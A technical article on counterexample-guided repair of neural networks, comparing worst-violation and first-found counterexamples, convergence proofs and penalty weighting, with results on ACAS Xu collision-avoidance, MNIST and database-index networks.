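# Choosing and Weighting Counterexamples When Retraining Neural Networks

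## The retraining loop and the choices it leaves open

Counterexample-guided repair corrects a trained neural network that breaks a stated requirement. A search tool looks for counterexamples, which are inputs on which the network breaks the requirement. Further training on those inputs adjusts the network's weights, and the search runs again, until it finds no counterexamples or time runs out. The method matters most where a wrong output could hurt someone, as in aircraft control, driving or medical diagnosis, because good average performance is not enough there. A faulty network usually has infinitely many counterexamples, but training can use only a few, so someone has to decide which ones to include and how heavily to weight each.

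### Specifications, counterexamples and satisfaction functions

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) trained a network to predict the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace. Pulina and Tacchella considered this range safe and required the network never to predict a position outside it. Such a requirement, called a specification, states that for every input in a given set (here the permitted joint angles), the output must lie in a given set (here the numbers from −0.35 to 0.35). A counterexample is an input in the first set whose output falls outside the second.

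The network's estimated error was 0.024 metres, which Pulina and Tacchella call very satisfactory by ordinary standards. But their tool found joint angles that sent the prediction beyond 0.55 metres, and it proved that no counterexample existed only when they widened the limit to 0.575 metres.

A satisfaction function turns the yes-or-no question of whether an output is permitted into a number. For the arm, with y as the predicted position, one can take f(y) = 0.35 − |y|. Predictions of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.55 then score 0.05, −0.05 and −0.20. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) requires only that the function be non-negative exactly when the output is permitted. Many functions meet this requirement for the same specification, so "the worst violation" always means the worst according to the chosen function. *SpecRepair*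 (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard way to combine conditions, which is to take the smallest margin when all of them must hold and the largest when any one is enough.

### ACAS Xu and its property 2

The usual test bed for repair methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of over two gigabytes, a size that raised concerns about using it on certified avionics hardware. They then explored an array of 45 small neural networks that fits in less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the networks. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that specify its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous piece of advice determine which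 network applies. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and outputs a score for each of five actions: "clear of conflict" (keep course), a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system advises the action with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, of which the second has become the standard repair task. Its input set covers intruders that are distant and much slower than the aircraft itself: in the networks' own units, a distance of at least 55,947.691, an own speed of at least 1,145 and an intruder speed of at most 60, at any angle. In that situation "clear of conflict" must never be the least-advised action, which means that it must never have the highest score. With y₁ as its score and y₂ to y₅ as the scores of the four turns, the satisfaction function is

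f(y) = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁

and it is negative exactly when "clear of conflict" scores worse than every turn. (Boetius and colleagues print the maximum over all five scores, which could never give a negative value; the version in *SpecRepair*, given here, leaves y₁ out.)

Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, while the later repair papers count 34 faulty networks. Katz and colleagues also report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 is therefore more a benchmark for repair methods than a known hazard in flight.

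### The loop, step by step

1. A search tool looks through the specification's input set for points where the satisfaction function is negative.
2. A selection rule picks, from what the tool offers, the counterexamples to train on. If the tool returns one counterexample at a time, the tool itself is in effect the selection rule.
3. Training resumes, now with two aims: to keep performing the original task and to bring the satisfaction function up to zero or above at every counterexample on the list.
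4. The search runs again on the changed network. If it finds a new counterexample, that one joins the list and another round begins.

Boetius and colleagues write the underlying problem as an optimisation with infinitely many constraints. With θ for the network's weights, J(θ) for a measure of how badly the network does its ordinary task, and X for the input set, one would like to

minimise J(θ) subject to f(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

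No training procedure can handle a separate constraint for every point of a continuous set, so in round N the loop trains the network with only the constraints at the counterexamples x₁, …, x_N found so far. It then searches for a point where the resulting network violates one of the omitted constraints. The loop works if a small number of constraints can stand in for the infinite set, and the selection rule determines which ones are included.

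The idea of feeding a verifier's output back into training dates at least to Pulina and Tacchella. Their tool checked a simplified model of the network whose range of possible outputs always included the real one. An input could therefore break the requirement in the simplified model even though the network itself got it right. Pulina and Tacchella treated these spurious counterexamples as likely weak spots, and they report that adding them to the training set gave safer networks. The stricter form of the loop, with constraints that the new weights must satisfy, came later. Boetius and colleagues credit it to a 2020 paper by Goldberger and colleagues.

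Counterexample-guided program synthesis, which Solar-Lezama and colleagues described in 2006, is an older, related method. A solver proposes a program that behaves correctly on a short list of test inputs, a checker looks for an input on which the program fails, and that input joins the list. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the process must end, since each can join the list only once. Boetius and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not carry over to networks whose inputs are distances and angles. The question of which counterexamples to choose had also already come up in program synthesis. *Are There Good Mistakes?*, published by Jha and Seshia in 2014, gives an ordering of counterexamples that includes "most violating" as one case.

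### What the search tools put on offer

A verifier is a search tool that always finds a counterexample if one exists, so an empty result proves that there are none. An optimal verifier finds the most-violating counterexample, which is the input with the lowest satisfaction value in the whole input set. An early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, so its result depends on the order of the search, not on severity. Most downloadable verifiers are early-exit, but sometimes a setting can switch a verifier between the two modes. Boetius and colleagues ran the verifier ERAN in both. For ACAS Xu, ERAN splits the input set into pieces, examines several in parallel, and either stops when any piece yields a counterexample or works through all of them.

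Falsifiers are faster than verifiers but lack their guarantee. The most common kind, called the basic iterative method (BIM) or projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated gradient steps. It starts at a random point in the input set, steps in the direction that lowers the satisfaction function fastest, moves back into the input set if the step led outside, and repeats. Because it keeps lowering the function, it can find a worse violation than an early-exit verifier would return, as Boetius and colleagues saw on a network that classifies handwritten digits. But it can also stop at a local minimum when the function may be lower elsewhere. On the ACAS Xu networks, all of which violated property 2, it generally found no counterexample, even though Boetius and colleagues ran it from ten starting points each time.

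### The choices

Severity is the most obvious criterion for choosing counterexamples. If the network's output changes smoothly across inputs, a correction that raises the value of the worst violation above zero should do the same for many of the milder ones around it, so the loop should need fewer rounds. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues say that the most severe counterexamples led to more successful repairs in their experiments than the first ones found, though they give no figures for the comparison. Boetius and colleagues proved that a loop using first-found counterexamples can run forever. However, a mild violation takes less computation to find, and correcting it may need only a small change to the weights, which ought to disturb less of the network's other behaviour.

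Variety could matter because neighbouring counterexamples are largely redundant. The evidence comes from a somewhat different kind of repair. In *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) split the input set into small regions. In each region where the property fails, they use a single counterexample to guide adjustments to the outputs of a few units until the region passes verification. They argue that one is enough because counterexamples within a small region closely resemble each other, and correcting one often corrects the rest. If the same holds under retraining, a second counterexample from the same region would add little compared with one from elsewhere. For property 2, they had between 2 and 22 regions to repair per network. Some of those regions may adjoin one another, but the count at least suggests that one counterexample often won't represent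 them all.

The reason to use several counterexamples per round is that searching for them is slow. In the runs of Dong and colleagues on ACAS Xu, verification took up 99.98% of the total time. Retraining takes longer than the small adjustments they made, so verification's share would be smaller, but finding ten useful counterexamples in little more time than it takes to find one could still save a good deal. The risk is that many counterexamples at once may require conflicting changes to the weights. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried using several at once on a digit classifier with 97.8% test accuracy, which they repaired so that small disturbances of chosen images would not change its answer. When they repaired one image at a time, all 100 repairs succeeded and accuracy after repair was 96.0%. With groups of ten, all ten repairs succeeded and accuracy was 93.1%. With groups of 25, three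 of four repairs succeeded and accuracy was 93.5%. The number of requirements grew along with the number of counterexamples, so their effects can't be separated. Boetius and colleagues wanted to study only the quality of counterexamples, so they made every tool return just one.

The last choice is the penalty weight. Retraining typically adds a penalty for each remaining violation to the ordinary training loss, and the weight determines how much that penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss. A violation remains after training if its weight is too low. Raising the weight too far may remove the violation but damage behaviour that was fine before. Unequal weights are also a soft form of selection, since giving a counterexample zero weight has the same effect as leaving it out.

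### Measuring the result

The number of rounds is a poor measure of running time. An optimal verifier may need fewer rounds but save no time, because each search takes longer. A slow search can also lower the success rate, because researchers set a time limit. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues and Boetius and colleagues both set it at three hours per ACAS Xu network.

Side effects are harder to measure. For an image classifier, researchers compare test accuracy before and after repair. The ACAS Xu training data are not public, so researchers compare the repaired network with the original instead. Boetius and colleagues made this comparison on a grid of more than 24 million inputs per network, excluding the counterexamples, on which the repair was supposed to change the answer. They report accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two networks agree, and mean absolute error, the average difference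 between their scores. Repairs with similar errors can differ greatly in accuracy. For the network labelled N₂,₇, repair with an early-exit verifier gave 99.5% accuracy and an error of 0.17, while repair that began with a falsifier gave 14.5% accuracy and an error of 0.16. Presumably two scores are so close over much of this network's input range that a tiny shift reverses their order.

The choice of test inputs also affects the measured side effects. Dong and colleagues compared their repaired ACAS Xu networks with the originals on 10,000 random inputs from the property's input range, again excluding counterexamples, and found an average agreement of 97.51%. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested the same tool on uniformly sampled inputs, the median agreement was 87.6%. Side-effect figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

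The remaining outcome is how the network performs on unseen violations, meaning counterexamples not used in training. Success on the training counterexamples doesn't measure this. In *SpecRepair*, for instance, the retraining step ends only when no listed counterexample still violates the specification, so if the step ends, the failure rate on that list is necessarily zero. Retraining can achieve this by changing the network's output only near each listed input, leaving the rest of the violating region unchanged.

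One test is to hold back some of the counterexamples that the search found and count how many the retrained network still gets wrong. This test can't reveal the kinds of errors that the search misses, so a second test with a different search method is needed. Boetius and colleagues found that when their falsifiers could find no more counterexamples, the verifier often still did, so several more rounds were needed. On ACAS Xu, the gradient-step falsifier would have passed most of the faulty networks before any repair. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that networks retrained on adversarial inputs often fail against new attacks adapted to those networks.

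A verifier that finishes its search without finding a counterexample proves, or nearly proves, that the network has the property it checked. Katz and colleagues note that their tool can't give a strict guarantee because it computes with rounded numbers. For a network too large to verify, the best available evidence is its failure rates on held-out counterexamples and on counterexamples from another search method.

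## Training on the worst violation or the first one found

Boetius and colleagues compared training on the worst violation with training on the first one found, using proofs about when the repair loop must end and experiments on 234 repair tasks. The proofs favour the worst violation. In the experiments, training on the worst violation often took fewer rounds, but training on the first one found usually took less time on the two larger kinds of network.

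### A loop that never ends

The proof that first-found counterexamples can fail uses a model with a single adjustable number, θ. For an input x between 0 and 1 the model outputs θ − x. The specification requires that the output never be negative, so the output can serve as its own satisfaction function. The measure of ordinary performance is |θ|, which training keeps as small as the constraints allow. The repair problem is then

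minimise |θ| subject to θ − x ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 1],

and its solution is θ = 1.

With no constraints yet, training gives θ = 0. Every x above 0 is then a counterexample, and an optimal verifier returns the worst one, x = 1, where the output is −1. Retraining with the constraint θ − 1 ≥ 0 moves θ to 1. The next search finds no counterexamples, so one constraint was enough to eliminate infinitely many of them.

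An early-exit verifier might return x = 1/6 instead. Training moves θ only to 1/6, because a larger value would raise |θ|. The next search returns 1/4, and training moves θ there. Later searches return 3/10, 1/3, 5/14 and so on, with the N-th point at 1/2 − 1/(N+2). Each point is a counterexample to the current model, but θ never reaches 1/2, so every input from 1/2 to 1 stays in violation however long the loop runs. The returned violations also shrink, from 1/6 to 1/12 to 1/20. By the 99th round the returned violation is below 0.0001, while the worst one is still above 0.5.

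The trap depends on training that stops exactly at each constraint. Suppose instead that training must clear each constraint by a margin of 0.1, so that θ − x ≥ 0.1 at every listed point. Any new counterexample lies above the current θ, and training then raises θ to 0.1 above that point. So θ rises by more than 0.1 per round, whichever counterexample the search returns. After at most ten rounds, θ has passed 1 and the loop ends. The drawback is that θ may overshoot slightly, finishing as high as 1.1.

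Repair tools use such margins, though much smaller ones. Boetius and colleagues set the margin at 0.0001 in their experiments, which in this example would guarantee only that the loop ends within 10,000 rounds. The sequence above would last 98 rounds before its next point no longer broke the requirement, and that sequence is an unlucky one. If the search picked at random from all the violating points, the gap between θ and 1 would halve on average in each round, and with the same margin the loop would typically end after about ten. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee that the loop ends with first-found counterexamples, but it shows little about how they usually behave.

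### Where the worst violation guarantees an end

If the loop ends and its last training step found a global minimum, no other repair that meets all the constraints can have a lower loss. That step minimised the loss under only some of the constraints, so every such repair was available to it, and the final search showed that its result meets every constraint. For a deep network, though, training will at best find a local minimum.

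For linear models, Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop must end if every search returns the worst violation. When the satisfaction value is a linear function of the input and the input set is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides, the value is lowest at a corner, so the worst counterexample is always a corner. There are only finitely many corners, so the search must eventually return one it has already found. Training has brought the satisfaction value there to zero or above, and since this is the lowest value anywhere in the set, no counterexamples remain.

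With five inputs, a box has 32 corners, so the loop needs at most 32 counterexamples. With the 784 pixels of a small digit image, the box has about 10²³⁶ corners, so the guarantee is of no practical use. The same argument covers a single rectified linear or sigmoid unit, whose output only rises or only falls as one input increases and the others stay fixed. Starting from any worst point, one can therefore move each input in turn to an edge of the box without raising the satisfaction value, and reach a corner that is equally bad.

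When the corner argument applies, the worst points are known in advance and retraining doesn't need a loop. Boetius and colleagues tested this on 100 linear models from learned database indexes, which predict where a number stands in a sorted list of 190,000 integers. Each requirement covers a short interval of possible numbers and limits how far the prediction may stray from the true position. Only the two ends of an interval can be its worst points, so they gave a standard optimisation solver both ends of every interval at once. With an allowed error of 100 positions, this method repaired 72% of the models. *SpecRepair*, which they limited to two rounds, repaired 58%, and Ouroboros, an earlier counterexample-guided method that they allowed five rounds, repaired 30%. With an allowed error of 150 positions, the figures were 97%, 94% and 77%. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists,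 apart from a small safety margin for rounding errors, so no retraining could have repaired the models on which it failed.

None of this applies to deep networks. The satisfaction value of a deep network can reach its lowest point anywhere inside the input set, and that point can move whenever training changes the weights. The proof depends on the search returning the same point twice, which may never happen here. Boetius and colleagues leave open whether the loop always ends for a deep network with a bounded input set, even with an optimal verifier.

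They show that training on the worst violation can fail when the input set is unbounded. One of their examples has two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x), which must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. Training tries to keep the first output small. The best solution is θ = −1, which makes the first output 1 regardless of x. If training starts at θ = 0, every x from 0 upwards is equally bad, and the search may return x = 0. Training can fix that point while keeping the first output at 0 by moving θ to 1. Now every x from 1 upwards is equally bad, and if the search returns x = 1, training moves θ to 2. The loop moves θ further from the solution in every round, even though each counterexample is a worst violation. If the inputs ran only from 0 to 10, the same loop would stop once θ reached 11. The usual repair specifications do have bounded inputs, so this example is weak evidence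 that the method would fail on them.

### Older results on the same choice

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) prove a much more general guarantee in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*. They study designs that must work under uncertain conditions, such as an antenna array whose antennas may each sit slightly out of place. Their method finds the best design for a list of conditions, searches for the condition under which that design does worst, adds that condition to the list, and repeats. This is the same as the repair loop, with the design replacing the network's weights and the conditions replacing its inputs. The loop stops when the worst violation is no larger than a tolerance V. The proof that it must stop goes as follows.

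1. Suppose that the search in some round returns a condition under which the current design violates a constraint by more than V.
2. Every later design has to satisfy the constraint under that condition. The constraint's value there must therefore differ by more than V between the current design and any later one.
3. Suppose also that the constraint's value changes by at most G for each unit of distance between designs. Then any two designs the loop produces lie more than V/G apart.
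4. A bounded region has room for only finitely many points that far apart.

If the designs have n adjustable numbers and lie within a ball of radius R, this gives at most (1 + 2RG/V)ⁿ rounds. Mutapcic and Boyd print the bound without the 2, apparently because they used a diameter as a radius. They work with convex problems so that each optimisation step is tractable, but they point out that the convergence proof does not need convexity.

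The proof doesn't need the worst violation either. Step 2 works for any violation larger than V, and the exact search only ensures that the loop doesn't stop while such a violation remains. A first-found search that ignored violations smaller than V would give the same guarantee. A search that returned any violation would also give it, if training cleared each constraint by a margin of V. This is why the margin of 0.1 worked in the one-parameter example. In that example, n and G are 1 and R is 1/2, so the formula gives 11, close to the ten rounds counted directly.

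The bound is too large to be useful for networks. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 adjustable numbers, so even if the expression in brackets were only 2, the bound would have about 4,000 digits. The argument also depends on training always satisfying every constraint on the list and on the weights staying within a bounded region. Mutapcic and Boyd say that in practice the loop needs far fewer rounds than the bound, typically about ten for their problems.

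They worry more about an approximate search, which may underestimate the worst violation and end the loop too early. To prevent this, they search with the greatest available effort before accepting a design. In one test with 50 variables and 100 uncertain constraints, they compared an exact search with one accurate only to within 10%. The exact search reduced the true violation faster, but it also added more constraints to the list in each round because it caught every violated one.

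In another test, they had no exact search. The task was to push two masses joined by springs into a target position, with six physical quantities uncertain, and they checked only the 64 combinations of extreme values. Six rounds cut the worst deviation from 0.68 to 0.15. They then ran local searches from those 64 combinations and tried random values, and found nothing worse. In network repair, the verifier that runs after a falsifier also checks for violations the first search missed, but its answer is close to a proof.

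*Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) compares two verifiers for program synthesis, one that returns arbitrary counterexamples and one that always returns the smallest counterexample in some fixed order. It proves that whenever some learner can always find the right program from smallest counterexamples, some learner can also do so from arbitrary ones. This result seems at first to contradict the one-parameter example. In one of the paper's illustrations, the task is to find a rectangle on a grid of whole numbers, with points ordered by their distance from the centre. A learner that starts by accepting every point and receives the nearest wrong one each time soon finds all four sides. Arbitrary counterexamples could lie anywhere outside the rectangle, but the theorem implies that some learner can still find the rectangle from them.

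In the proof, the learner finds the smallest counterexample itself. It submits a cut-down version of its candidate program that accepts at most the input 0, then one that accepts at most the input 1, and so on. The first version to draw a counterexample reveals the smallest one. The learner then continues as if the verifier had returned that input for the whole program.

The repair loop can't do this because it always submits the network that training has just produced, and it can't try inputs one after another when they are distances and angles on a continuous scale. The most-violating counterexample is only loosely a case of the smallest one, though Boetius and colleagues treat it that way. Jha and Seshia fix the order of the inputs beforehand, whereas the order of severity can change every time training changes the network. Their theorem also concerns only whether a learner eventually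 succeeds, and finding one smallest counterexample this way may take a great many queries. An early-exit verifier could similarly get close to the worst violation by repeatedly searching for a violation larger than some threshold, but each search takes time.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that restricting the search for counterexamples can make some new families of programs learnable but make others unlearnable. The restriction draws on work on debugging, which suggests that a failure is most informative when it lies close to a case the program gets right. Jha and Seshia therefore require each counterexample to be smaller than some correct example the learner has already seen. One family that becomes unlearnable consists of programs that accept every whole number below some limit. Any number that such a program wrongly accepts is larger than all the correct ones, so the restricted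 verifier never returns a counterexample and the learner never finds out that its limit is too high. With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner can raise its limit one step at a time until the first counterexample appears.

### Rounds and running time in practice

Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on four sets of repairs:

- 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2.
- 50 repairs of a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each repair covers a different group of 25 training images, and changing the pixels of any of them by up to 0.03 must not alter the answer.
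- 100 repairs of a network with 20 hidden units, called CollisionDetection, that predicts whether two moving particles will collide. Each covers ten inputs, with permitted changes of up to 0.05.
- 50 small networks from database indexes. Each picks the block of a sorted list, out of 304, that holds a given number, and may miss by at most one block.

They ran the same verifier in both modes with the same retraining procedure, which comes from *SpecRepair*. Every search returned a single counterexample. (With 25 images in one specification, a round could presumably still add one constraint for each image that failed, but this applied to both modes.) They report median running times over ten runs, except for ACAS Xu, where they ran each repair once, and they count two times as equal if they differ by at most 30 seconds. Boetius and colleagues give these shares of the repairs in each set:

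| Task | Fewer rounds with worst | Fewer rounds with first-found | Same number of rounds | Faster with worst | Faster with first-found | About equally fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 79% | 18% | 3% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| MNIST digits | 56% | 20% | 24% | 6% | 86% | 8% |
| CollisionDetection | 56% | 28% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 74% |
| Database index | 0% | 0% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 92% |

Where a row's shares don't add up to 100%, the rest are mostly failed repairs.

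Training on the worst violation took fewer rounds than training on the first one found on three of the four tasks. On ACAS Xu, its advantage was probably larger than the table suggests. The optimal verifier failed to finish repairing six networks, about 18%, within the three-hour limit, and training on the first-found violation supposedly took fewer rounds for the same share of networks. If those are the same six networks, training on the worst violation took fewer rounds in 27 of the 28 repairs that both modes completed, and the two modes tied in the other.

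But those rounds took a long time. On ACAS Xu, using the worst violation never saved more than 30 seconds. It also lowered the success rate because more repairs ran out of time. Rep
air succeeded in 82.5% of the ACAS Xu cases and 96% of the MNIST cases with the optimal verifier, compared with 100% of both with the early-exit verifier. On the two smaller tasks, the two verifiers had equal success rates, 90% for CollisionDetection and 92% for the index networks.

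The endless loop of the one-parameter example did not appear. According to Boetius and colleagues, repairs failed either because time ran out or because retraining couldn't remove the listed counterexamples, and none of the failed repairs had taken an unusually large number of rounds. They don't know why repair ends so reliably with first-found counterexamples and leave the question for future work. Part of the answer may be that the proof requires a verifier that finds the mildest violations, and nothing steers an ordinary verifier towards them. Retraining by gradient steps may also tend to overshoot a constraint by more than the required margin.

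For networks of this size (up to about 65,000 parameters, in the digit classifier), an early-exit verifier is the better default. This result depends on searching being the slow part. If each retraining took much longer than a search, saving rounds would matter more, and training on the worst violation could also take less time overall. No repair paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison, so the evidence comes from one group, one verifier and one retraining procedure.

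### Severe violations from a fast search

A falsifier can also find severe counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues tested repairs that began with a falsifier and used the early-exit verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more. On the digit network, the falsifier BIM was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier. When it found a larger violation, it could save repair rounds as the optimal verifier did, but in much less time. Repair that began with BIM was the fastest method in 70% of the MNIST cases, compared with 26% for the early-exit verifier alone and none for the optimal verifier alone.

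The advantage depends on the task. On ACAS Xu, where BIM was no help, Boetius and colleagues used SpecAttack, a falsifier from the *SpecRepair* paper that searches the input set more globally. SpecAttack was also about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier, and it often reduced the number of rounds. But total running time fell by less than they had expected, because some repairs took more rounds with SpecAttack and others produced a network on which the final verifier runs took longer than usual. On the digit network, SpecAttack was hardly faster than the verifier and tended to find milder violations, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Neither speed nor severity alone predicts which search will finish a repair first, and Boetius and colleagues say the properties that matter are not yet well understood.

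### Side effects

Correcting milder violations might be expected to disturb the rest of the network's behaviour less, but the experiments show hardly any such effect. These are the median accuracies after repair, counting only cases that every method repaired:

| Task | Worst violation | First-found | BIM first | SpecAttack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99.6% | 99.6% | not used | 99.6% |
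| MNIST digits | 97.4% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| CollisionDetection | 89.8% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Database index | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

The ACAS Xu figures measure agreement with the original network, and the index figures are for training data. First-found counterexamples did slightly better than the worst ones, by 0.1 percentage points on the digit task and 0.4 on the collision task. Neither choice consistently gave a lower average error in the scores of individual ACAS Xu networks. For N₂,₁ the error was 0.10 after training on the worst violations and 0.15 after training on first-found ones, while for N₃,₁ it was 0.22 and 0.14. The medians leave out the six ACAS Xu networks on which the optimal verifier ran out of time, so they can't show whether the choice matters more in difficult repairs.

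These accuracies also don't show how well a repair generalizes beyond its specification. For the digit network, the verifier's final check covers only small changes to the 25 chosen images. Boetius and colleagues don't report whether training on worse violations made the network more robust on other images. To preserve accuracy, they recommend keeping the same search tool and adjusting the initial penalty weight to the size of the violations.

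## Weighting each violation in the loss: repairing aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The tests comparing the worst counterexamples with the first ones found all used the retraining procedure from *SpecRepair*, which sets penalty weights by trial and error. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues give every counterexample the same weight at first, then raise the weight of those that training fails to correct.

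### The penalised loss and the doubling rule

Let cᵢ(θ) be the value of the satisfaction function at counterexample i when the network has weights θ. With J(θ) again for the loss on the ordinary task, training minimises

J(θ) + Σᵢ μᵢ · max(0, −cᵢ(θ)),

where μᵢ is the penalty weight of counterexample i. If three counterexamples have satisfaction values of −0.2, −0.05 and 0.1 and penalty weights of 1, 2 and 1, they add 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the loss. The third adds nothing because the network now gets it right.

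The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set μᵢ = 1 for every counterexample on the list.
2. Define cᵢ(θ) by applying the satisfaction function to the network's output at counterexample i.
3. If no listed counterexample still violates the specification, return the network.
4. Build the penalised loss from the current penalty weights.
5. Train the network on its original data with this loss, starting from its current state.
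6. Double μᵢ for each counterexample that is still in violation, and leave the other penalty weights alone.
7. Go back to line 3.

Within a round, penalty weights never fall, and they have no upper limit. A corrected counterexample stays in the loss, so its penalty returns if the network violates the requirement there again during later training. As printed, the algorithm resets every weight to 1 when a new round begins, even for counterexamples that needed a higher weight before.

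A weight may also double because the training run was too short, even if the weight was already high enough. When Boetius and colleagues repaired their digit network, they trained it for only a tenth of a pass through the training data before checking the counterexamples again.

### Linear and squared penalties

*SpecRepair*'s penalty is linear, so doubling the violation doubles the penalty. A squared penalty is smooth and punishes large violations more heavily, but it has a weakness that a one-parameter example shows.

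Suppose the ordinary loss is θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and the requirement is θ ≥ 1. With the linear penalty, training minimises θ² + μ·max(0, 1 − θ). Below 1 the slope is 2θ − μ, so the minimum is at θ = μ/2 until this value reaches 1. With the squared penalty, training minimises θ² + μ(1 − θ)², and the minimum is at θ = μ/(1 + μ).

| Penalty weight μ | θ with linear penalty | θ with squared penalty |
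|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.94 |

The linear penalty meets the requirement at μ = 2, and higher weights change nothing. The squared penalty doesn't meet it at any weight. The ordinary loss has a slope of 2 at θ = 1, so the penalty needs a slope at least as steep in the opposite direction to hold θ there. The linear penalty's slope has magnitude μ right up to the boundary, while the squared penalty's has magnitude 2μ(1 − θ), which falls to zero as θ approaches 1.

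*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) explains why in general. A smooth penalty has zero gradient where the requirement is just met, so the solution can stay there only if the ordinary loss also has zero gradient at that point, which it usually doesn't. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) draws the same contrast between smooth and kinked penalties for deep networks, where a kinked penalty can produce a solution that meets the constraints at a finite weight.

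Adding a small safety margin lets the squared penalty remove the violation completely, but only with a large weight. If training aims for θ ≥ 1.0001, θ rises to 1 once μ reaches 10,000, which takes 14 doublings from a starting weight of 1. *PENEX* (2025), which uses a squared penalty for a different constraint on neural networks, warns that large weights make the loss ill-conditioned, meaning it curves far more steeply in some directions than in others. In the example, gradient descent at μ = 10,000 is unstable unless the step size is below about 0.0001. Steps that small would make training very slow for any part of a network that the penalty does not affect.

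The linear penalty has a smaller problem. At exactly μ = 2, gradient steps move θ towards 1 from below without quite reaching it, so the check in line 3 would fail and the weight μ would double again to 4. The steps then carry θ across the boundary.

In a real network, the threshold isn't known in advance because it depends on how sharply the correction increases the ordinary loss. Searching for it by repeatedly doubling the weight takes little compute. If every training run reached its minimum, the final weight would be less than twice the threshold, unless the starting weight was already too high. An excessive weight is harmless in the example, but in a network it can cause large early steps that disturb other outputs before the penalty drops to zero.

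The gradient of the linear penalty is μᵢ times the gradient of the satisfaction function, so it does not depend on the size of the violation. A severe counterexample therefore affects each update no more strongly than a mild one in its neighbourhood, but it affects training for longer because its penalty has further to fall before it reaches zero. A squared penalty would give the severe counterexample a larger gradient from the start.

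This may partly explain why Bauer-Marquart and colleagues saw more successful repairs with the most severe counterexamples. Their appendix compares three optimisers that search for counterexamples to property 2 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, and the one they chose found the most severe violations. But the comparison doesn't cover the repairs that each optimiser's counterexamples would have led to.

### Duplicates as hidden weights

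Suppose the search returns four counterexamples so close together that the network's outputs for them are almost the same. If each has weight 1, their penalties add up to about 4·max(0, −c(θ)), the same as the penalty for one counterexample with weight 4. In the example above, θ is 0.5 after the first training run with one copy of the requirement and 1 with four copies.

That becomes a problem when a lone counterexample elsewhere needs a different change to the network, because the cluster starts with four times the total weight. If the first training run corrects neither, all five weights double and the ratio stays at four to one. The lone counterexample catches up only after training has corrected the cluster, when only the lone counterexample's weight keeps doubling. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them does not change the ratio. Dividing each weight by the number of near-copies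 would restore the balance, but someone would first have to decide how close two inputs must be to count as copies.

*SpecRepair* limits the problem by looking for one counterexample per property in each round. Duplicates can still arise if properties overlap, as when two training images are nearly the same. They can also build up if the list carries over from round to round and each correction barely fixes the last counterexample.

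The scale of the satisfaction function also acts as a weight. Replacing f with 10f leaves the set of violations unchanged but multiplies their contribution to the loss by ten. So even if every counterexample starts with the same weight, their relative influence still depends on the satisfaction functions chosen.

### Repairs of aircraft and image networks

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared *SpecRepair* with three other methods. nRepair is the region-by-region method of Dong and colleagues. DL2 (Fischer and colleagues, 2019) adds logical requirements to the training loss at a fixed weight. Minimal modification (Goldberger and colleagues, 2020) uses a verifier to compute a small change to the network's weights directly.

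The aircraft task had 36 instances, 33 of them repairs of property 2. The other two tasks each had 100 single-image repairs, in which the image's label had to stay the same when pixels changed by up to 0.03. One task used MNIST digits, and the other used CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Task | Method | Repaired | Median accuracy afterwards | Median time (seconds) |
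|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | *SpecRepair* | 28 | 99.5% | 573 |
| ACAS Xu | nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 |
| ACAS Xu | DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 |
| ACAS Xu | Minimal modification | 0 | none | 10,832 |
| MNIST | *SpecRepair* | 100 | 96.0% | 164 |
| MNIST | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 36 |
| MNIST | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 18,839 |
| CIFAR10 | *SpecRepair* | 88 | 69.6% | 4,270 |
| CIFAR10 | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 |

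The paper's appendix gives *SpecRepair*'s median time on ACAS Xu as 300 seconds instead of 573 and doesn't explain the difference. DL2's times on the image tasks are sums over five runs with different weights, so a single run was much shorter. nRepair cannot handle the type of network used for CIFAR10, and the verifier that minimal modification uses produced no counterexamples on the image tasks.

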